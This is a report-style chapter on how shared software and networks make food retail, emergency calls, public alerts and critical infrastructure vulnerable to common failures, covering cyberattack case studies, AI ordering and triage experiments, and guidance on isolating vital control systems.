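A shopper who finds one supermarket empty can usually buy food at another, unless both depend on the same planning software, wholesaler or payment system. Four cyberattacks show what happens when one of these fails.

| Attack | Reach | Duration | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Sweden, July 2021 | About 700 of 800 stores closed | All stores open again within six days | Payment by phone app |
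| Blue Yonder, November 2024 | Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Starbucks and others | About five days at Sainsbury's, ten days to replace the systems at Morrisons | Picking sheets made by hand, then a new in-house system |
| Co-op, Britain, April 2025 | Co-op's own stores and independent societies it supplies | About two weeks without normal ordering | Manual work in depots, priority for remote stores |
| UNFI, United States, June 2025 | A wholesaler serving over 30,000 locations | Three weeks until core systems were back | Manual order processing |

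Coop's Swedish shops had food but could not take payment for it. The attackers exploited software from the American company Kaseya, which a Swedish IT provider used to manage equipment for several businesses. BusinessLIVE's *Swedish chain closes 800 stores due to worldwide ransomware hit* (2021) reports that the attack affected a tool for updating Coop's tills remotely, and that the state railways and a pharmacy chain were also disrupted. According to The Nomad Today, the attack stopped both the staffed and self-service tills, so neither could replace the other. Four days after the attack, about 550 stores were open, many taking payment only through an app, which was a useful backup because customers could pay without the tills.

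Blue Yonder's customers included Asda, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco and Waitrose, so one fault could have disrupted five large British supermarket chains at once. Morrisons and Sainsbury's had problems, but Asda and Waitrose told The Grocer that they were not affected at the time. The ransomware was in Blue Yonder's private cloud, so customers running the software elsewhere may have avoided it. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reports that Sainsbury's had its service back by the following Tuesday.

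Midcounties Co-operative is a separate company from Co-op, and its chief executive, Ponsonby (2025), wrote that the cyberattack on Co-op affected none of Midcounties' systems. Its shops still ran short because Co-op's depots supplied them. Co-op owns the convenience chain Nisa, but Nisa had its own ordering system and depots, which kept working. *Co-op updates on recovery after cyber attack forced empty shelves* (Sillars, 2025) lists Nisa among the chains with shortages, but Co-op executives later told members of parliament that the attack had not affected it, and a Nisa shop told its customers the same during the attack. If they are right, Nisa's separate supply chain gave it more protection than Midcounties got from being a separate company.

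Sharing systems is also cheaper. Co-op (2026) has since set up a single division to handle buying and logistics for about 8,000 stores, and says this will improve prices. The change could also make more of those stores depend on the same systems.

None of these attacks disabled all the food shops in a country. The Co-op attack had its worst effects in places without a competitor. These included some rural areas where, according to the BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales*, the local Co-op is the only large supermarket.

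### What people could do by hand

UNFI, the main supplier to Whole Foods, discovered an intrusion into its computer systems on June 5, 2025 and shut them down, leaving some shops short of bread and ice cream. By June 13, it was shipping from the vast majority of its distribution centers but still could not accept electronic orders (UNFI, 2025). Manual workarounds cost about $20 million in extra labor, spoilage and inefficiency, while lost sales came to $350 million to $400 million, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). These figures suggest that UNFI was limited mainly by how much food people could move by hand, rather than by the extra cost of moving it.

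Morrisons had more trouble. A spokesman said at the time that it had reverted to a backup process. But its logistics director, Ross Eggleton, later wrote that the company had lost 21 warehouses at seven locations with "no contingency", and that staff created a manual one on the first day. In his account, reproduced in Logistics Matters' *Morrisons group director for logistics on the firm’s ransomware comeback* (2024), a million cases were on warehouse floors and another half a million were waiting on suppliers' vehicles.

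Handwritten picking sheets are useful only if staff know what is in the warehouse, and Morrisons could not see its stock levels for four days. Staff had to count everything in the depots and then recount the affected products in 500 stores. Some suppliers had all their chilled orders cancelled for a day, and Morrisons warned its wholesale and convenience customers that availability of some lines could fall to 60%. LBC (2025) reports that availability had not fully recovered two months later.

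Co-op was better prepared, since its leaders had rehearsed this kind of attack and it had paper systems for its depots. An executive said of those systems at a British parliamentary hearing, "They were there, but it is about how often you test them" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Much of the disruption came from Co-op's decision to cut off part of its network before the attackers could deploy ransomware. It then had to tell suppliers it could not place orders, and The Grocer reported that some shops had no milk or fresh produce for days.

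All of Co-op's stores stayed open during the attack, which its executives attributed partly to an air gap around the payment systems. They said the attack had not affected payments, but The Grocer reported that contactless payments had failed at nearly one in ten stores. Customers there could still use cash or enter a PIN. Co-op estimates that the attack cost it £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit.

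These attacks hit ordinary software, and none of the disruption came from a machine-learning model's mistake. Blue Yonder sells AI forecasts, but its customers lost them because the host computers stopped working. The cases are therefore not evidence that competing shops would receive the same bad forecast.

### AI agents that place orders

Orders can also go wrong without an attack. In the beer distribution game, a training exercise from the 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Players cannot see one another's stock, and deliveries arrive after a delay. When customers buy a little more, the retailer orders extra to be safe, the wholesaler adds more to that order, and the swings grow on the way to the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect, and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) attributes it to players who panic, hoard and overreact.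 Researchers measure it by dividing the variance of a company's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio above 1 means the company amplifies swings.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players in a supply chain game with language models. Their best setup cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. However, the agents' performance was inconsistent. Over 30 runs under identical conditions, a supply chain managed by GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, orders varied more from run to run the closer a company was to the factory, even though customer demand was the same each time.

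Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 samples did not make the orders more consistent. Voting among copies of one model also helped little in other experiments. A fixed spending limit worked better because it blocked huge orders after a shortage. It reduced costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a similar game, and all of them amplified swings in demand. The retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, and the supplier's varied 13 to 179 times as much. The agents often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order. A standard ordering rule also amplified swings, by about 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier. Customers were little affected, since every model met at least 94% of demand in every game. When Amar repeated one game with the same customer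 demand, the ratio of variation in the supplier's orders to variation in demand went from 8 to 134, so three games per condition are too few to rank the models.

Joo and colleagues tested the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In normal weather, all four had average ratios below 1 at every company, meaning they smoothed out swings in demand. Their behavior changed after a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port, later raised to 70%. Terra ordered about as much extra stock as a simple rule based on the expected shortage would give, while the other three ordered 1.8 to 3.3 times as much. Even the retailers and wholesalers, which the port did not supply directly, stocked up.

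The warning raised average costs for all four models, though the increase was statistically clear only for Opus and Sonnet. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer's stock. When the port closed as forecast, the importer's backlog was three times as large as it would have been without the warning.

Every agent in a chain used the same model and read the same warning, which probably explains why they tended to stock up together. Supermarkets that used the same model might also do this and exhaust their shared suppliers before a storm arrived. Joo and colleagues did not test competing chains or give the warning to human players. People hoard too, so it is unclear whether AI agents would make these shortages worse.

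### Rerouting food after a local shock

Digital planning is most useful when the damage is local. If a flood closes one depot, a planner with up-to-date records can see which other depots have stock and reassign deliveries, while staff working on paper would have to phone each one. Simulations give some support for the value of shared information. When Long and colleagues gave every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. In the typhoon simulation, a simple rule of building a small extra stock at the importer in response to the warning cut the typhoon's expected cost by about 11%.

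Uniform software can also make repairs faster. Morrisons set up a new warehouse system at one site, copied it to the next and converted a site each night. If each site had run a different system, they might not have failed together, but replacing them would probably have taken longer.

While its ordering systems were down, Co-op rerouted food to remote stores where it was often the only grocer, at the risk of emptier shelves in towns, according to Retail Gazette's *Co-op reroutes stock to rural stores amid cyber attack disruptions*. It needed working lorries, food in the depots and managers who knew which communities had no other shop.

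Rerouting food works only if there is spare food elsewhere, which a global catastrophe might not leave, and someone knows where it is. The planning system is usually outside the area damaged by a flood, so it can still show where the food is. An attack on the planning system would leave the food and lorries intact but could put the stock records out of reach. A nightly copy of those records, stored separately and readable without the planning software, would give staff a starting point for rerouting by hand.

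## Emergency calls, dispatch and public alerts

A person in cardiac arrest can die within minutes, so an emergency service has less time to work around a computer failure than a supermarket with hours or days of stock on its shelves. The emergency service therefore needs backups that start quickly, and staff who notice at once that the main system has stopped working.

### From a call to an ambulance

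When someone dials 911 in the United States, the phone company passes the call to a routing system, which looks up the caller's location and picks the emergency center for that area. A call-taker confirms the address and asks scripted questions to judge how urgent the case is. Dispatch software ranks the waiting jobs and suggests the nearest suitable ambulance. A dispatcher sends the job to a screen in the vehicle or reads it over the radio, and the crew follows a navigation system to the address.

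A county's emergency manager usually writes public warnings in software from a private company. The software can phone, text or email residents who have signed up, and it can also pass the warning to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). IPAWS checks that the sender is authorized and forwards the message to mobile networks and broadcasters, so the warning also reaches people in the area who never signed up.

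### Where AI is in use

Many American emergency centers also answer a non-emergency line for things like noise complaints, and some now let AI take those calls. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that more than a dozen centers used a voice assistant from the startup Aurelian, which transfers callers to a person if they describe an emergency. A missed transfer could delay an ambulance for someone with chest pain who called the wrong number.

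Prepared and Carbyne sell software that transcribes and translates emergency calls as they happen, but the call-taker still decides what help to send. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, agreed to buy both companies in 2025, so centers that chose different products may end up with the same supplier. In Copenhagen, a machine-learning model has analyzed calls and alerted call-takers to possible cardiac arrests.

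In March 2025, Seoul's fire service began testing an AI system that can answer up to 240 emergency calls at once when all its staff are busy. The system asks callers what has happened and puts the most urgent ones through first, so its mistakes can affect who gets help soonest.

AI also translates some public warnings. The US National Weather Service uses software from the company Lilt for this. In April 2025, the Associated Press reported that the translations had stopped because the contract had lapsed. They resumed later that month.

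### What AI could improve

The main argument for using AI in emergency centers is that the centers are short of staff. A 2023 survey by two American emergency-dispatch associations found that about a quarter of 911 jobs had been vacant between 2019 and 2022. If AI handles non-emergency calls, the remaining staff can answer emergencies sooner. In a disaster, when there can be more calls than any realistic number of staff could answer, a system like Seoul's may be better than a recorded message asking callers to wait. Live translation can also save the time it takes to bring an interpreter onto the line.

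Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, ran a model on recordings of 108,607 calls made in Copenhagen in 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model recognized 84% of the arrests and the dispatchers 73%, and the model was typically ten seconds faster. But only about one in five of its alerts was correct.

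*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), a randomized trial by Blomberg and colleagues, tested whether the model's alerts helped dispatchers. Dispatchers were shown alerts in half of the calls the model flagged. They recognized 93.1% of the arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may be better than people at recognizing a cardiac arrest from a call, but the trial did not show that adding it to a dispatch center improves recognition.

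### Backups on the same system

None of the following failures involved AI, but they show what emergency services already share.

| Case | Shared element | Reach | Time to detect | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 911 outage, April 2014 | A call-routing hub | 81 emergency centers in seven states, over 6,600 failed calls | About two hours to see how far it had spread, six to find the cause | A second hub, after a manual switch |
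| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Security software | About 8.5 million computers, including some in emergency centers | Obvious at once | Handwritten notes, other phone numbers, backup computers |
| Optus, Australia, September 2025 | A network gateway | More than 600 emergency callers | About 13 hours | Other mobile networks, for a few callers |
| CodeRED, November 2025 | One company's alerting software | Local governments in at least 15 US states | Unclear, but the attackers say they got in nine days before the shutdown | Alerts sent by the state, broadcasters, social media |

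The 2014 outage began in Englewood, Colorado, at a hub run by the company Intrado. According to the US communications regulator's report, *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (FCC, 2014), the hub's software numbered each call it sent over an older type of phone line, but only up to a preset limit. When it reached the limit just before midnight on April 9, it stopped connecting those calls. More than 11 million people lost some or all of their 911 service for up to six hours.

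When an emergency center stops receiving calls, a neighboring center normally takes them. In this case that would often have failed, because the neighbor received its calls through the same hub. Routing calls for several states through two hubs had reduced costs, but it had also made centers that looked separate depend on the same hub.

Service returned almost immediately once staff manually switched to Intrado's other hub, in Miami. That hub had a counter too, but it had not reached its limit, probably because Miami had handled fewer calls. If Intrado had divided calls evenly between the hubs, both counters might have reached their limits at about the same time. The company later raised the limit at both sites.

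Comcast's phone customers had a more independent fallback. Comcast's contractor TCS ran its own staffed call center, and the two companies redirected Comcast's 911 calls there. The FCC also argues that well-designed internet-based 911 networks can be more reliable than the older ones, and it had earlier concluded that internet-based networks would have reduced the disruption from a severe storm in 2012.

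On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed an estimated 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages*. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, so a backup center that ran on Linux could have kept working.

In New Hampshire, call-takers could see 911 calls on their screens from just after 1 a.m. but could not answer them. *New Hampshire 911 Determines Cause of Outage* (2024), from the state's Division of Emergency Services and Communications, reports that the backup was handling calls normally by 3:30 a.m. and the main system was back at about 4 a.m. The backup may therefore have restored normal service as little as half an hour sooner. Phoenix and Portland could still answer calls and recorded the details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's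 *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). Alaska and Middletown, Ohio, had trouble with the 911 calls themselves and published other numbers to call.

These centers were exceptions. The National Sheriffs' Association's *Sheriffs Guidance on 911 Service Outages* (2024), issued the same day, counted fewer than five agencies reporting outages. Phone networks and FEMA's alert systems also kept working. Where the update did hit, however, full recovery of state and local computers took up to a week, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*.

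The attack on CodeRED disabled two public warning channels that had looked separate. Counties used the software both to phone residents and to send alerts through IPAWS, the federal alert system. They lost access to CodeRED on November 10, 2025, and FEMA then disconnected agencies that used it from IPAWS as a precaution. According to *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025), Beltrami County, Minnesota, could still ask the state to send mobile alerts, which took longer, but had no way to phone residents. Fort Worth, Texas, could still send mobile alerts through backup arrangements, according to the city's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025).

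The company also had trouble restoring its data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that the replacement service used a copy from March 31, more than seven months old, so some accounts were missing. According to SecurityWeek, the attack did not affect the national Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television broadcasts.

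### Failures that raise no alarm

A 911 center can stop receiving calls without noticing, because the outage may look like a quiet night. In 2014, Intrado's hub produced thousands of alarms about calls that had not gone through, but the software classed them all as minor and staff overlooked them. An unrelated outage in Oregon also misled the engineers for several hours. Some centers in northern California learned that they had lost calls only when FCC investigators contacted them afterward.

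TCS noticed the problem because it was sending out many more calls than it was receiving address requests. An emergency center normally asks TCS's database for the caller's address when it receives a call, so the gap meant that calls were not arriving. Intrado later added a similar check, an alarm based on the share of calls completed in each 15-minute period.

The Optus failure lasted even longer because almost everything else on the network worked. On September 18, 2025, engineers from the contractor Nokia were upgrading a firewall, a device that filters network traffic, and took it out of use without redirecting its calls. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls, but not calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports an independent review's finding that only 105 of the 605 callers who initially failed to connect eventually got through.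 The outage was linked to two deaths.

Optus had several chances to notice the outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by a software reliability specialist, lists the mistakes that the review identified. Engineers assumed an alert was a side effect of the upgrade. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a regional failure. Customers who complained reached call-center staff who had not heard of any outage and looked for a fault in the caller's phone.

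The post criticizes the review for blaming careless engineers without examining why their decisions had made sense to them. Earlier upgrades of this kind had left the firewall in service, but this time an engineer isolated it as a precaution. Like the safeguards Perrow describes, the extra step helped cause the failure.

Telstra, which answers all Triple Zero calls before passing them to the police, fire or ambulance service, saw nothing unusual either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra answers about 32,000 calls a day. That is roughly 18,700 in 14 hours, so 605 missing callers would have lowered the total by about 3%, which is within normal variation. In the affected part of the Optus network, about three-quarters of emergency calls failed, so a separate monitor for that region should have shown the failures quickly.

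Mobile phones can fall back on another company's network to place an emergency call, but only 66 of the 605 callers got through that way. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that the switch could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which the caller heard silence, and many people probably hung up. The other networks were working, but callers had no way of knowing they needed to wait. The regulator ACMA (2026) has taken Optus to court, alleging that it breached its emergency-call duties 1,005 times.

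Emergency calls can be the last service to recover, even when an outage is obvious. Telstra's network failed on July 8, 2026, disrupting trains, card payments and more than 600 emergency calls. The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week* reports that most services were back by 4 p.m., but problems with Triple Zero lasted until 1:30 p.m. the next day. Telstra had also given a start time for the outage that was nearly an hour too late, according to SBS News' *Independent review finds Telstra failed to prioritise systems behind major network outage* (2026).

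### Why AI triage could fail silently

An AI triage system can rank calls wrongly even when every call connects and every screen works. If it ranks a stroke below a broken wrist, the ambulance for the stroke patient arrives later and the one for the wrist patient earlier, so the average response time may not change.

The Copenhagen figures illustrate how hard such an error would be to notice. At its measured accuracy, the model would flag about 3,700 calls a year, or 3.4% of the total, and miss 146 cardiac arrests. If a faulty update lowered the share of arrests it recognized from 84% to 60% without changing the number of false alarms, the model would miss about 367 arrests a year but still flag 3.2% of calls. Alerts would fall from about 10.1 a day to 9.5, while the daily number already varies by about three by chance. A supervisor who only counted alerts would therefore need more than three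 months to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

Comparing the alerts with what ambulance crews found would be much faster. Over two weeks, the supervisor would expect about six missed arrests and find about 14. Like the check TCS used, this comparison tests whether the service achieved its intended result, not whether the software is running. A second model could also review the calls, but it might miss the same patients.

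Human dispatchers also make triage mistakes that nobody notices, as their 73% shows. But a tired dispatcher affects only their own calls, while a faulty model update affects every call at once. As with grid devices, installing an update at a few centers first would limit the harm, provided someone there compares its rankings with patients' outcomes before other centers install it.

### Going back to paper

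A center that loses its dispatch software can continue by hand if it has the following:

- phones that staff can answer without the failed computers
- printed question cards and forms
- paper maps and a current list of ambulances and their locations
- a radio system that doesn't depend on the dispatch software
- enough people who have practiced working this way

The Medical Priority Dispatch System, a widely used set of triage questions, began as printed cards, so paper triage is feasible. Finding the caller is harder without automatic location data, particularly if the caller is lost or can't speak.

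Centers can also take fewer calls when working by hand, and fewer still if they have cut staff after adopting AI. Suppose a center gets 90 emergency and 60 non-emergency calls an hour, and each call takes three minutes with computers or five on paper. Ten call-takers can handle all 150 calls with computers. On paper they can handle only 120, enough for every emergency call if the center closes its non-emergency line. But if the center has cut its staff to six because AI answers the non-emergency line, they can handle only 72 calls an hour on paper, and the queue grows by 18 emergency callers an hour. The center could keep its paper fallback by using AI to relieve its call-takers without cutting their number.

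A disaster can double the number of emergency calls, and then even ten call-takers would fall behind. They could save time by asking only for the address and the main problem, but that would make it harder to tell which patients are most urgent. Radio can also slow dispatch. If each job takes two minutes of talking on a shared channel, the channel can handle at most 30 jobs an hour, however many ambulances are free.

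A computerized backup can also be too small. When BT's system for answering Britain's 999 calls failed in June 2023, the first attempt to switch to the backup failed because the instructions were poor and staff were unfamiliar with the process. The regulator Ofcom found in 2024 that the backup then had trouble handling the number of calls. Nearly 14,000 call attempts failed over ten and a half hours. A useful drill would run the backup at the call volume of a busy night, with only the staff who would normally be on shift.

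## Disconnecting backups from networks

Disconnecting a backup from networks and simplifying it are separate decisions. Paper forms still work when a dispatch center's network fails, partly because nothing connects them to it. A water plant can also run with no link to the outside, even if it uses modern controllers, its own servers and a learned model, so an attacker on the internet can't reach it. But such an attacker can reach even a simple pump with a single float switch if its supplier can turn it off through a mobile-phone modem.

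### Separation and isolation

In July 2026 Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published a guide with CISA, the FBI and other agencies on how to disconnect essential equipment and keep it running. The guide, *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems*, distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A control system is physically separate if it shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers, with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the system and continue operating.

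Separation removes coupling factors, such as shared switches and servers. Isolation also requires a site to run without outside services. A substation with its own switches and servers is separate, but it can't stay isolated for long if its clocks need a signal from head office. Separation has to come first, because staff can't cleanly unplug a control system that shares a switch with the office.

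Disconnecting is not enough if the service then stops. After a breach of its office systems in 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its control systems as a precaution. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify: Guidance for Australian critical infrastructure*, the shutdown stopped 8,850 km of pipeline and caused a week of fuel shortages on the US East Coast. Similarly, when Co-op cut off part of its network, it could no longer order food normally.

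An isolated control room is usually the ordinary control room with its outside links cut. Operators can use it to run the service without the network, but it has the same software faults, aging parts and flood-prone basement. Operators who need protection from those problems need a second system.

### The CI Fortify program

Under the Australian guidance from October 2025, operators should be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. CISA followed in May 2026 with a US version that calls for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their control networks. Matthew Rogers, CISA's lead for industrial control systems,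 said in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) that the program is about what to do when cybersecurity fails.

Three months is long enough to meet the definition of a catastrophe fallback. MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025) warns that many existing plans cover isolated events but not sustained outages or shortages. The US guidance is not binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to refer to it after an incident (*CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). CISA has begun pilot assessments of operators, but the regional offices that will do much of this work have lost many staff. Neither Australian document gives an example of an operator that has run in isolation for three months.

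The July guide has six steps. Operators first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. They then identify critical customers, such as military sites and other lifeline services, and set a target for supplying them, for example in megawatts or gallons of water a day. A modest target makes isolation easier because staff have less equipment to run. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that energy and transport companies can put some customers ahead of others when capacity is short, but water systems aren't designed to work that way.

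In the third and fourth steps, operators group their networks by importance and exposure, then map every connection to the vital ones. These connections include office systems, suppliers' remote access, cloud services, other utilities and any phone company cables that carry the traffic. Many operators will struggle with the mapping. In an article reposted by longform.social, an executive at the security company Elisity said that most operators can't list the third parties they depend on. Elisity could benefit from that view, but the utilities' poor records of what their AI systems had done suggest the claim is plausible.

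The fifth step is to build the points where staff can disconnect, and to remove dependencies that would stop the site from working afterward. Some are easy to miss:

- **Login.** A control-room computer may check passwords against a server in head office, so disconnecting could lock out the operators.
- **Naming.** Computers often find one another through a service that translates names into network addresses. Without it, two machines in the same room may be unable to connect.
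- **Time.** A computer clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or two and a half minutes over three months. That may be harmless for a pump schedule, but it makes logs from different machines hard to compare.
- **Certificates.** Devices use digital certificates to prove their identity, and these expire. If a site renews them every 60 days from an outside server, it could pass a one-day isolation test and still fail in the third month.
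- **Recovery files.** The firmware and settings needed to rebuild a controller may be on an office server, or the software may refuse to start until it contacts the supplier's licensing server.

Removing these dependencies also makes attacks harder. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can’t Patch a Running Plant* describes shared login, naming and backup services as possible routes into industrial plants.

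The last step is to write an isolation plan, keep a paper copy and test the plan. The agencies recommend periodically isolating all the vital systems together, because testing only some of them can miss a dependency. For example, one control system might get the time from a second, which gets it from head office. If a test cuts off only the first system from head office, it can still get the right time from the second. Only a test that cuts off both would reveal that neither has its own clock.

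### Five stages at a transmission company

An operator can cut links in stages. The July guide illustrates this with a fictional electricity transmission company. Its table lists what the company disconnects and the likely consequences for staff.

| Stage | What the company disconnects | What staff would probably have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to control systems | Travel to the site |
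| 2 | Remote access from elsewhere on the premises | Work in the control room or at the equipment |
| 3 | All links between control systems and other company systems | Carry schedules, forecasts and maintenance records across by hand |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other utilities' control systems | Exchange some readings by phone or radio |
| 5 | Every remaining link | Run the network without live data from neighbors or the regional grid operator |

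Stage 1 costs little and closes the kind of remote access that the attackers in Poland used. Stage 5 gives the most protection, but the company loses information it needs to balance its network with its neighbors'. The agencies advise companies to decide in advance what will trigger each stage. A company that waits for proof of an intrusion may give the attacker time to plant something that works without a connection, but one that goes to stage 5 at every warning will pay for weeks of unnecessary manual work.

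Good network design lets a site cut connections more selectively. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, describes three options. A site with a poorly protected network can disconnect only by cutting all its outside links. A site that has divided its network into controlled zones can revoke one compromised supplier's access and leave the others connected. A site with suitable hardware can cut everything except a one-way flow of readings to the outside.

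Staff have to check that disconnected systems stay disconnected. The agencies recommend inspecting routing tables and regularly trying to send messages between the two sides. Otherwise, a forgotten modem or a technician's laptop could reconnect them without anyone noticing.

### Cloud-hosted and local models

If an AI model runs in a supplier's cloud, staff lose access to it when they disconnect from the network. Crowell & Moring list cloud-hosted tools, vendor support and remote monitoring among the services that CISA expects operators to manage without. If the model only forecasts demand, its loss is inconvenient, but a planner can start from last year's figures for the same week. The loss is more serious if the model sends commands, because a fixed rule or a trained person has to take over at once.

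A model on a local computer keeps running but may lose some of its inputs. A demand model that relies on an outside weather forecast would have to work with old or missing values, and if the software fills the gap with the last forecast it received, the output may still look normal. A crisis severe enough to justify isolation is also likely to change how people use electricity, so the model would operate in unfamiliar conditions while its supplier could not send updates to correct it.

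Isolation can't remove a defect the model already has. If a hundred isolated substations run copies of a model that misjudges ice storms, every copy will misjudge the same storm. Isolation does protect the substations from a bad update the supplier sends later. Emergency centers would have avoided the faulty CrowdStrike update if they had disconnected beforehand, though they had no reason to.

Under the Australian guidance, operators should keep tested offline copies of the firmware and settings for their vital systems. For a local model, the equivalent would be copies of the model, the software that runs it and the code that prepares its inputs, along with a spare computer powerful enough to use them. An older version would also be useful if the current one proved faulty.

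The NCSC principles recommend that monitoring and analytics systems observe equipment without being able to control it. A site that follows this advice can still control its pumps and breakers if it loses its model. It can also use a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. After cutting its other links, the site could still send readings through the diode to a cloud model, which could look for faults but couldn't send commands back. Staff would have to get the model's advice by phone and decide whether to follow it, so this arrangement would fail if either the phones or the cloud service failed.

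### Attackers already inside

The agencies are pressing operators to prepare now because some attackers already have access. The Australian Signals Directorate identifies Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state-sponsored group that has targeted infrastructure in the United States and Asia-Pacific since 2021. Intelligence agencies fear that China could use such access for sabotage if it invaded Taiwan, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In April 2026, six US agencies confirmed that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting internet-facing control devices and had disrupted some operations. *What CI Fortify Asks Utilities to Spend* (2026), by BlackBerry's Ramon Pinero, describes an attack in late July that disrupted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The joint guide was published a day or two later, on July 28.

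AI has since made attacks cheaper and faster. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes how attackers combine hacking tools originally built for security testing with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The agents search exhaustively and learn from failed attempts, so they can take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October, and CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

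The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This suggests that most operators should fix passwords, exposed devices and missing updates before they spend heavily on isolation. But the NCSC could count only detected attacks, and it describes current AI tools as noisy and easy to detect. An intruder who has been inside a network for years is less likely to appear in its figures. AI capabilities are also improving. On December 1 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

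Isolation blocks new commands from outside, but it won't necessarily stop an intruder who is already inside, because malicious code can act on a timer or when a particular reading appears. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that operators also need controls inside the network. CI Fortify's second goal, rebuilding, addresses this problem, but it requires clean copies from before the intrusion, which may be hard to identify if the attacker arrived years ago.

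### What gets across the gap, and what doesn't

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, showed that attackers can reach equipment that has no network connection. It spread through Windows computers to isolated control systems at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, probably on a USB drive. There it changed the speed of uranium centrifuges and damaged about 1,000 of them, according to ISACA's *Securing Legacy OT Systems in the Modern Threat Environment*. Few groups could have carried out the attack at the time because it required detailed knowledge of the equipment.

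Isolated sites rely on USB drives and similar media to move files, and the computers that scan those drives for malware may stop receiving updates themselves. Even a small risk per transfer adds up. If one transfer in a thousand carries malware that the scanner misses, a site that makes two transfers a day has about a 16% chance of at least one infection over 90 days. With two transfers a week, the chance would be about 2.5%.

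Missed software updates may matter less at an industrial plant than in an office. Many plants already wait months for a maintenance window, and the Cloud Security Alliance describes some that still run Windows XP. An attacker also has more trouble exploiting an old flaw in a machine they can't reach. The danger rises when the site reconnects, because by then AI tools may have found many new flaws in software that nobody has updated for three months. Staff should therefore bring in and test the missing updates before restoring the links.

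Isolation also prevents outside specialists from seeing what is happening. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, can preserve their view, but the July guide warns that operators can install one incorrectly. Many programs wait for a reply before sending more data, and a diode can't carry that reply.

Some services can't disconnect every site. A transmission company's substations, for example, are spread over hundreds of miles and have to exchange readings to operate safely. The company can reserve its own fibers in a cable for this traffic. If it has to use a phone company's network, the agencies recommend encrypting the traffic with dedicated devices and treating the network as hostile. They count this as effective isolation. It keeps intruders out, but the substations still depend on the phone company and would lose contact if its network failed.

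Cutting links to neighboring operators can make a cascading failure harder to stop. Control links gave protection against such failures in simulations by Korkali and colleagues, and a company that reaches stage 5 gives up some of that protection. If many companies use the same national warning as their trigger for disconnecting, hundreds of control rooms could lose their links to one another within an hour, much as Germany's solar inverters could have disconnected at the same frequency. The agencies tell operators to work through such dependencies with their neighbors in advance. Staggering the triggers, or agreeing on which links to keep until last, would also help.

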